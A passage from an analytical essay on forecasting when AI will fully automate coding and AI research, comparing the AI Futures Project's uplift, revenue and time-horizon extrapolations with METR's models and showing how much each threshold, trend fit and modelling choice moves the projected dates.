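Lifland's median from this method was December 2028, and revisions in May 2025 moved it to March 2030. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both of its AI 2027 methods with the model described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than before, largely because the group now expected AI to help less before then.

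Models have since become much better at this kind of task, and Claude Opus 4.6 did very well on several RE-Bench problems in early 2026, but no superhuman coder has appeared yet. When the AI Futures Project compared the AI 2027 scenario with events in August 2026, it estimated that progress was 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario.

Newer tests suggest that there was still a real gap to close after RE-Bench. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to invent a training method that matched a recent human one the models had never seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

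*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from across AI research, each with a working baseline and a best possible score. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, closed an average of 29.7 percent of the gap between the baseline and the best possible score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was at about the same point on RE-Bench in early 2025, scoring 0.6 out of an assumed maximum of 2.0.

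A forecaster who extends RSI Bench scores will face the same choices. On a logistic curve, rising from 29.7 percent to 90 percent takes three and a half times as long as rising to 50 percent. The top score on some tasks may also be unreachable, because it requires a loss of zero, meaning no prediction errors, and no model can achieve that on ordinary text. This may partly explain why no model averaged more than 6.2 percent on the pre-training tasks.

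### Extrapolating coding uplift

Because the required horizon and the acceleration of the trend were both so uncertain, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to coding uplift in August. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they subtract 1 and assume that the rest grows exponentially:

> months to go = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

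Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. In January 2027, engineers would be three times as fast as without AI, rising to five times in June and nine times in November.

The same S-curve applies to uplift if uplift is one divided by the share of the work left to people, as in Kwa's simple model. Uplift minus 1 is then the automated share divided by the remaining share, the same ratio as for a benchmark score with a ceiling of 100 percent. An uplift of 2 means that AI has automated half the work, and an uplift of 20 means 95 percent.

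The full AI Futures Model puts the ceiling slightly above 100 percent, because otherwise people would always be better at some coding. As a result, uplift grows faster than exponentially as the Automated Coder milestone approaches.

In the full model, the median uplift at that point is 32 rather than 20. Kokotajlo and the others chose 20 because the model leaves out the option of letting AIs do some tasks less efficiently than people would. Using 32 in the simple formula adds 0.7 doublings, or three and a half months. By comparison, Kokotajlo's requirement of one work-year and Lifland's of 125 are seven doublings apart. Varying the target uplift from 10 to 100 would shift the date by only 17 months.

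A reader commenting on the August post objected to using uplift at all, because however much AI speeds people up, that doesn't show that it can work without them. If AI has automated 95 percent of the coding and the company fires its engineers, nobody is left to do the other 5 percent. Setting the target at 20 assumes that AIs could do that part too, if only slowly or at a high cost. An uplift study can't test this assumption, because the people it studies are still there to do the work AI can't.

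Definitions of full automation also vary. The Automated Coder has to match a company that has human coders and no AI. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) imagines the leading company firing its whole technical staff, and requires that progress on relevant benchmarks slow by less than 25 percent. Suppose a team of people and AIs works 20 times as fast as the people alone. The AIs would need to match the people's original speed to pass the first kind of test, and exceed 15 times that speed to pass the second. Cotra called the 25 percent threshold pretty arbitrary, and warned that when powerful AI seems a few years away, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast.

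### How large is the uplift now?

The target may be less uncertain now, but current uplift is hard to measure. The table applies the formula to the evidence Kokotajlo considered in August and keeps the five-month doubling time.

| Present uplift | Evidence | Date for a target of 20 | Date for a target of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Apr 2030 | Aug 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | May 2029 | Aug 2029 |
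| 1.7 | Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour | Aug 2028 | Nov 2028 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 | Sep 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Sep 2027 | Jan 2028 |

Changing the estimate of present uplift moves the date by 31 months, while changing the target moves it by less than four months. The first row is an extreme case. METR thought its results were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study that might require them to work without it.

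Measurement error matters most when the uplift is small. A study of working programmers could easily miss the difference between an uplift of 1.04 and one of 1.2, but that difference is more than two doublings of uplift minus 1, compared with 1.6 doublings between uplifts of 2 and 4.

The growth rate comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months because the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. Using three and a half months instead moves the date from May 2028 to November 2027.

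If staff always exaggerate uplift minus 1 by the same factor, the doubling time will still be right. But the two surveys weren't alike, since the first figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

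The range had widened by the autumn. In October, Anthropic's staff reported in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them 12 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that even a sevenfold speed-up is implausible. Tadepalli calculates that a speed-up of that size would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98 percent of its researchers, or 91 percent of its computing power for experiments, than give up frontier AI.

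OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trade-offs. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 40 percent of the team's headcount, or 30 percent of its computing power, to keep using frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3x. The total speed-up should be higher, since the baseline is an older model rather than no AI.

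Neither number quite measures coding uplift. If they did, the formula would put the Automated Coder four months after the October poll with an uplift of 12, and 30 months after it with an uplift of 1.3.

### Extrapolating revenue

Revenue is easier to measure than uplift. A comment on Kokotajlo and colleagues' spring update suggested watching for when AI coding revenue was about to exceed the combined income of all software engineers. The August method is more general: it relates the leading AI developer's annualised revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), then extends that relationship to the revenue the forecasters would expect when the Automated Coder arrives.

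Revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which was about a year's rise in the index. The forecasters expected growth to slow, and used a median growth rate of five to seven times a year. At sixfold growth, an error of a factor of two in the required revenue moves the date by nearly five months, and an error of a factor of ten moves it by 15 months.

Extrapolating revenue has some of the same problems as the horizon method, since nobody knows how much an AI company will earn when it can replace its programmers. Revenue also depends on things other than the AI's ability, such as profit margins and how much computing power the company uses to serve customers.

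The growth rate also depends on which companies are included. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the combined revenue rises, total growth speeds up even if neither company grows faster.

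Extrapolating uplift, revenue and time horizons gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also feed into the same larger model. Kokotajlo and the others acknowledged that they might have favoured inputs that confirmed their views, though they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing inputs. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's output before choosing the uplift inputs.

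Their overall forecasts were also far apart. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance to dates after October 2070.

### The November forecast

These forecasts lasted less than three months. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This milestone covers research as well as coding, and is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones, even if the humans were the best in the world.

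The main reason for the change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast (about 2^0.8). In August, the probability of an effect that large by November was below 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three.

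They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | Jul or Sep 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in uplift per ECI point | Jul or Dec 2027 |
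| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast now | Feb 2027 |

The uplift method that the group had preferred in August gives the latest date. The last method gives a later date if its runs must also match a second estimate, a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because the runs then include slower growth.

All of this depends on how much AI has sped up research at one company. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate from 2 to 1.4. If 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI, AI's effect is about 1.3 with the lower estimate, rather than 1.7 with the higher one. An effect of 1.3 is near the top of the range that Redwood Research's Greenblatt had expected for this year, 1.15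 to 1.3, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders can't check which figure is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Tadepalli suggests that part of the acceleration could come from faster growth in the computing power used for experiments, which METR did not rule out as it did for training. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental computing power makes progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks such growth is very likely, since a company whose researchers have become more productive would want to give them more computing power. The 1.3-fold speed-up in researchers' work from OpenAI's survey would account for only a 1.1-fold acceleration. Tadepalli expects the real effect of AI to be larger, but not by much.

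Others moved their forecasts in the same direction as Lifland and colleagues, but not as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent.

### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's February 2026 model for METR needs no target horizon. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and its median date for automating 99 percent of AI research and development is around 2032. Kwa made the model conservative on purpose. In it, automation approaches but never reaches 100 percent, and tasks that AI can't do yet delay the rest.

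The share of tasks that AI can automate follows a logistic curve:

> share automated = σ(v × (log effective compute − log effective compute at which half is automated))

The parameter *v* sets how quickly automation rises with capability. Effective compute must grow by a factor of e^(1/*v*) to raise automation from 50 to 73 percent. Kwa guessed that 1/*v* is between 1.5 and 4.2, so this factor could be between 4.5 and 67.

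The table gives a simplified calculation of how much this matters. It starts from 37.5 percent automation in January 2026, the middle of Kwa's range, and keeps effective compute growing 13-fold a year. That rate follows from Kwa's assumption that at the start of 2026 software efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold. The full model also includes slower growth in computing power after 2029 and faster research as automation increases.

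| 1/*v* | Doubling time of uplift minus 1 | 95 percent automation | 99 percent automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 months | Jan 2028 | Jan 2029 |
| 2.85 | 9 months | Nov 2029 | Sep 2031 |
| 4.2 | 14 months | Sep 2031 | May 2034 |

Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is at the fast end of Kwa's range, but the target also matters. In Kwa's model, 99 percent automation corresponds to an uplift of 100, and 95 percent corresponds to the AI Futures Project's target of 20. With the middle value of 1/*v*, that difference alone shifts the date by 22 months, a large part of the gap between May 2028 and 2032. The two models are only roughly comparable, since one covers coding and the other covers all of AI research and development.

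In Kwa's tests, the date was most sensitive to *v* and to how quickly software improvements get harder to find. But Kwa thought 99 percent automation would be delayed much beyond 2034 only if at least one of these were near the pessimistic end of its range, and past 2036 only if both were.

There is little data for estimating *v*. Kwa doubted that anyone could test the model on the years before 2026, because AI had automated so little of the research before 2025. Repeated uplift studies would help, and so would giving older models the jobs that people now give to newer ones. Kwa also suggested estimating *v* from time horizons, with a correction for the difference between benchmarks and real work. Lifland's 2025 range for that correction ran from a factor of 4 to a factor of 100.

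## Do the thresholds move the date more than the fitted trend does?

Changing the reliability level or capability target usually moves an extrapolated date further than the statistical error in the trend does. But for distant targets, the choice of which years to fit and whether to assume growth will speed up can matter more than the thresholds.

### What each error costs in months

The wait for a milestone is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left. If every doubling takes a month longer than expected, a target four doublings away comes four months late, and one ten doublings away comes ten months late. A higher target requires more doublings, and with constant growth each extra doubling adds one doubling time to the wait, however far away the target already was.

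In the running example, Claude Opus 4.6 starts from a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours in early 2026 and needs 3.8 doublings to reach a work-month. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, by Jonas Moss, gives a 95 percent interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the doubling time, a range that moves the work-month date by about five months. Raising the target to ten work-years, Lifland's median in 2025, adds 6.9 doublings, or about 28 months at four months each. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent adds 13 months.

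The table gives the wait in months from early 2026, at 50 percent reliability.

| Doubling time | 1 work-month | 10 work-years | Extra wait for the longer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 months (low end of Moss's interval) | 14 | 40 | 26 |
| 4 months (recent trend) | 15 | 43 | 28 |
| 5.1 months (high end of Moss's interval) | 19 | 55 | 35 |
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 27 | 75 | 48 |

Using the seven-month trend instead of the four-month one delays the extrapolated date by 11 months for the one-work-month target and by 32 months for the ten-work-year target. Changing the target moves the date much more than sampling error in the slope does, but for the longer target, the choice of trend moves it slightly more than changing the target does.

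The two choices also compound. Raising the target from a work-month to ten work-years and slowing the trend from four months per doubling to seven delays the date by 60 months, but the delays from making each change separately total only 39 months. The other 21 months arise because the extra doublings needed to reach the longer target also take longer, so there is no correct way to divide those months between the target and the trend.

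### How firmly the data fix the slope

Kwa and colleagues tested how much various sources of error affected their date for the work-month. For each source, they perturbed the data at random 10,000 times and recalculated the date. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the models, multiplied task lengths by random factors based on the spread of human times, and tried ten combinations of settings for the fit. The 80 percent interval for the date was about two years wide and centred on mid-2029.

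All of these tests kept the target at 167 hours and the reliability level at 50 percent. At the paper's doubling time of 207 days, requiring 80 percent reliability delays the date by 16 months. If the forecast starts from o3's 110 minutes, varying the doubling time across its whole 95 percent interval, 166 to 240 days, also moves the date by 16 months. Raising the target to ten work-years delays the date by almost four years, twice the width of the published interval for the date.

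A trend fitted only to models from 2024 and 2025 put half the probability in late 2026 or 2027, about two years before the researchers' central estimate. They had little confidence in this trend because it was based on seven frontier models, but it proved more accurate. Extended from o3, the 207-day trend reaches a 40-hour work-week in October 2027. At 143 days per doubling, the paper's figure for 2024 models, the horizon reaches it in January 2027. The best models had reached about a work-week by November 2026.

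Kwa and colleagues attributed most of their uncertainty to future changes in the trend and to whether the results carry over to real work. They warned that their sensitivity analysis left out both.

The November 2026 reanalysis by ErnestScribbler also found that the trend's slope is more certain than its level. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, which would move any date in the running example by nearly five months. A 10 percent error in the doubling time, which is larger than any variation of the analysis produced, would move the date for the work-month target by a month and a half and the date for ten work-years by about four months. The two errors move the date equally when the target is 12 doublings away, which for Opus 4.6 is about 25 work-years.

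Random errors in the human times matter less. Including them widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by only 14 percent.

In a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry listed other sources of error in the horizons. The table shows the size of each error in months for Opus 4.6, assuming horizons double every four months.

| Source of error | Effect on the 50 percent horizon | Effect on the date |
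|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | 4 months earlier or later |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 2.5 months later |
| Including the public tasks | 40% lower without them | 3 months later |
| Noise in task lengths | About 30% lower, possibly 0 to 60% | 2 months later, possibly 0 to 5 |
| Overestimated long tasks, if capped at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Less than a month later |

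Barry considered task selection the most important of these. For Opus 4.6, it mattered more than the first row suggests, since the ends of the model's 95 percent interval (5.3 and 66 hours) give dates for the work-month target that are 15 months apart. That gap is longer than the delay from requiring 80 percent reliability, but about half the delay from raising the target to ten work-years. Sampling error is therefore small for the slope but not for the newest model's horizon. Extrapolating from the fitted line instead of the newest model reduces the problem.

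### Errors that tilt the trend

An error that affects long tasks more than short ones changes the doubling time as well as the level. Kwa and colleagues found a probable example when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The doubling time was about 70 days, half the 143 days on METR's own tasks. SWE-bench annotators had estimated how long each bug would take an engineer slightly familiar with the code. For the easiest bugs, these estimates were too low compared with the times of METR's contractors. That shortened the horizons of weaker models, so later models seemed to improve faster. Starting from o3, a doubling time of 70 days instead of 143 makes the projected date for work-month tasks almost 16 months earlier.

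METR's own tasks may have the opposite problem if its stronger testers got the harder ones, the bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test for. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project also suspected this in December 2025, but guessed that it made little difference in practice. If stronger testers did get the harder tasks, METR has underestimated how long its hardest tasks would take an average tester, and the true trend is steeper than the measured one.

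By a rough calculation, correcting for this bias could bring the ten-work-year date forward by almost a year. Between the early GPT-4 models of March 2023 and Opus 4.6, the 50 percent horizon doubled 7.7 times in 35 months, or once every 4.6 months. If the bias grew steadily over that period to a factor of 2.3, the horizon would have doubled 8.9 times, or once every 3.9 months, and the extrapolation would start from an Opus 4.6 horizon of about 28 hours instead of 12.

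### Which years belong in the fit?

The slope has a narrow error bar only once the trend's starting year is fixed. METR's January 2026 doubling times are 196, 131 and 89 days for fits that start in 2019, 2023 and 2024. With these doubling times, extrapolations from Opus 4.6 put the one-work-month milestone 24, 16 and 11 months away, and the ten-work-year milestone 69, 46 and 31 months away. The starting year alone therefore moves the nearer date by 13 months and the further one by 38.

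In January 2026, Cotra guessed 24 hours by the end of the year, a compromise between two such trends. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra guessed higher because recent growth might be faster, and gave a 20 percent chance of more than 40 hours. Seven weeks later, after METR had measured Opus 4.6, Cotra expected more than 100 hours. Going from 24 to 100 hours takes about two doublings, or eight months at the recent pace. The work-week that Faisal reported in November lies between the two guesses, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

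The recent pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January suite, reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with threefold before 2024 (every 7.6 months). Like Kokotajlo, the post expected reinforcement learning to run out of room to expand, and it predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

Suppose the fast pace lasts until the end of 2026 and the slow one then returns. The work-month target is reached only three months later than it would be with continued fast growth from Opus 4.6, because the horizon is already about 100 hours when the slowdown begins. The ten-work-year target is reached 30 months later. At the fast pace, raising the target from a work-month to ten work-years adds 25 months, so the slowdown moves the ten-work-year date more than the choice between the two thresholds does.

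The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In early 2026, the fast trend was about two years old, so the rule would support extending it to early 2028. That covers the fast trend's work-month date of spring 2027, but not its ten-work-year date of late summer 2029. The slow trend had lasted seven years, since 2019, so it could be extended to 2033, which covers its ten-work-year date of spring 2032. A forecaster who followed the rule strictly would use the fast trend for near targets and give the slow one more weight for distant ones.

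The best period for fitting the trend may also depend on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can easily check answers in those subjects, and AI companies have trained their models heavily on them. Epoch found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine learning problems, but it had only about a year of data from before the first reasoning models, so it could have missed one. If the speed-up is limited to work that computers can check, a forecaster might use the recent trend for a coding milestone but not for one that also requires research judgment.

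### What the forecasting models depend on

Forecasting models such as the one behind AI 2027 put ranges on both the target and the trend, so their effects can be compared directly. Lifland and Jurkovic gave the doubling time an 80 percent interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The table shows how far each range moves the date, given their starting point of 15 minutes at 80 percent reliability. Each calculation holds the other input at its median and assumes constant growth.

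| | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Range of targets | 1 month to 1,200 years | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Effect of the target on the date | 62 months | 36 months |
| Effect of the doubling time on the date | 106 months | 64 months |

The doubling time affects the date more than the target does, even with Lifland's enormous range of targets. The forecasters' range for the doubling time is much wider than a statistical error bar, because it reflects the long-run trend, the recent trend and the faster growth on SWE-bench Verified. The starting point was also so low, at 15 minutes, that reaching ten work-years takes 16 doublings, and an error in the doubling time affects all of them.

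As AIs improve, fewer doublings remain, so an error in the doubling time moves the projected date less. Disagreement about the target moves it by the same number of months until AIs reach the lower targets. With Lifland's ranges, the two effects become equal when the 80 percent horizon reaches about 26 hours. If the horizon was around eight hours in November 2026, as a fifth of a work-week would imply, it was less than two doublings from 26 hours.

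Some modelling decisions involve neither input. In May 2025, Lifland revised both AI 2027 methods after suggestions from Peter Johnson and published how much each change moved the median, in months:

| Change | Time-horizon method | RE-Bench method |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Acceleration more likely at longer horizons | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of AI progress | +3 | +2 |
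| Software's share raised from 50 to 55 percent | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast for research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast for computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |
| Change in the median | +18 | +15 |

The rows don't add up exactly, because Lifland ran 5,000 simulations for each change and the resulting medians can be off by a month or two.

The largest change was to how research effort turns into progress. In the original model, if AI doubled the pace of software research, progress stayed faster indefinitely. In the revised model, each doubling of total research effort gives the same amount of progress, so each further step takes as much effort as all the work before it, and AI's help speeds up progress less. With constant growth at 4.5 months per doubling, a forecaster would have to make the target about seven times as long to get the same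 13-month delay. None of Lifland's changes altered the target or the initial doubling time.

The pattern was similar when the group replaced these methods in December 2025. With median parameters and accelerating growth, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributed the five years roughly as follows:

- A smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone: two years.
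- Slower growth in computing power and staff: one year.
- Treating computing power for experiments as an input to research: one year.
- New parameter estimates, mostly for the growth of time horizons: one year.

Lifland's target for full coding automation also rose more than twelvefold between the two models. Any delay this caused must be part of the last item, and 0.6 years of that item came from 80 percent horizons growing more slowly than expected. When growth is accelerating, even an increase this large adds little time.

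The newer model's date depends much more on the acceleration, the parameter that could move the Automated Coder's arrival by about two decades. Kwa, who pointed this out in a note for METR, suspected that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine its value.

The sensitivity comes from how the model uses horizons. According to Lifland and colleagues, they set the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. The target, the doubling time and the acceleration all affect that one number, so forecasters with very different assumptions can arrive at the same date. In the AI 2027 example, a target of 1.5 work-months was 45 months away with constant growth, while a target of 1,200 work-years was 48 months away if each doubling took 8 percent less time than the one before.

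The forecasters also adjust the model's dates by judgment. In December 2025, Lifland moved the median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. This shift was about as large as that from all the May 2025 changes to the time-horizon method combined.

Changes to the trend moved the group's 2026 forecasts more than changes to the thresholds did. In April, Lifland's median moved about as far as Kokotajlo's, although only Kokotajlo had lowered the target. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they shortened the doubling time partly because the trend was steeper on METR's new task suite, so some of the revision reflects a change in the measurements rather than in AI.

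The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues relied on METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic, but METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. A milestone 30 months away at the old pace would be 23 months away at 1.3 times that pace and 10 months away at three times. This uncertainty alone can move the date by 13 months, as much as raising the required reliability from 50 to 80 percent does in the running example.

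### Why more data can't supply the target

If models come out at a steady rate and scatter evenly around a straight line, doubling the length of the record cuts the error in the slope by almost two-thirds. Longer tasks, like those Kinniment and colleagues added in November, can also make the newest models' horizons more certain. But a longer record helps only if one straight line describes the whole period, and Moss's four growth formulas fit the same data about equally well.

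The exponential growth in time horizons is an observed pattern that the statistical method doesn't predict. As Fithian and Nguyen point out, METR estimates the horizons without using release dates and adds the dates only when drawing the chart. The method also doesn't determine which reliability level matters for a milestone. A time horizon can be defined for any success rate between 0 and 100 percent, and better estimates of those horizons wouldn't show which one to use.

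Evidence about the right target often comes too late to be useful. If AIs pass a proposed target and companies still need their programmers, the target was too low, but that doesn't identify the correct one. Studies of how much AI speeds up real work could help earlier by showing how usefulness rises with the time horizon, but forecasters would still have to extrapolate that relationship beyond current models.

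People who accept the same measurements can therefore have very different targets. Cotra thinks that few software projects are year-long tasks, because teams nearly always divide them. At the extreme, this would mean that AIs that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some managing the rest.

A target of 80 hours is eight doublings shorter than ten work-years, a difference of 32 months at the recent pace. Cotra doubts the extreme version, because dividing a six-month project cleanly into short tasks might itself be a two-month task. If the target is two months instead of 80 hours, the date moves about eight months later. More precise measurements of today's horizons wouldn't settle this, because the disagreement is about how well AIs could divide up work they can't yet do.

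A colleague of Cotra's at METR proposed measuring a task's difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. A project that would take years for one person might then count as a task of a few months. This would change the current horizon, the doubling time and the target, so a forecaster couldn't reuse a target from the old scale.

Published intervals often leave out the thresholds because the usual method, resampling, can't include them. METR can resample tasks, runs and models, but the target is a single value that a person chose. To include it, researchers would have to assign probabilities to different targets by judgment, and the resulting interval would mix that judgment with measured error.

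Lifland and Jurkovic did this for the target but fixed the reliability level at 80 percent. After the May 2025 revision, Lifland's 80 percent interval from the time-horizon method ran from April 2026 to 2052. METR's interval for reaching a horizon of one work-month (167 hours) was about two years wide. Much of the difference arises because METR estimated when the horizon would reach 167 hours if the trend continued, while Lifland also had to allow for uncertainty about which horizon was needed and how the trend would change.
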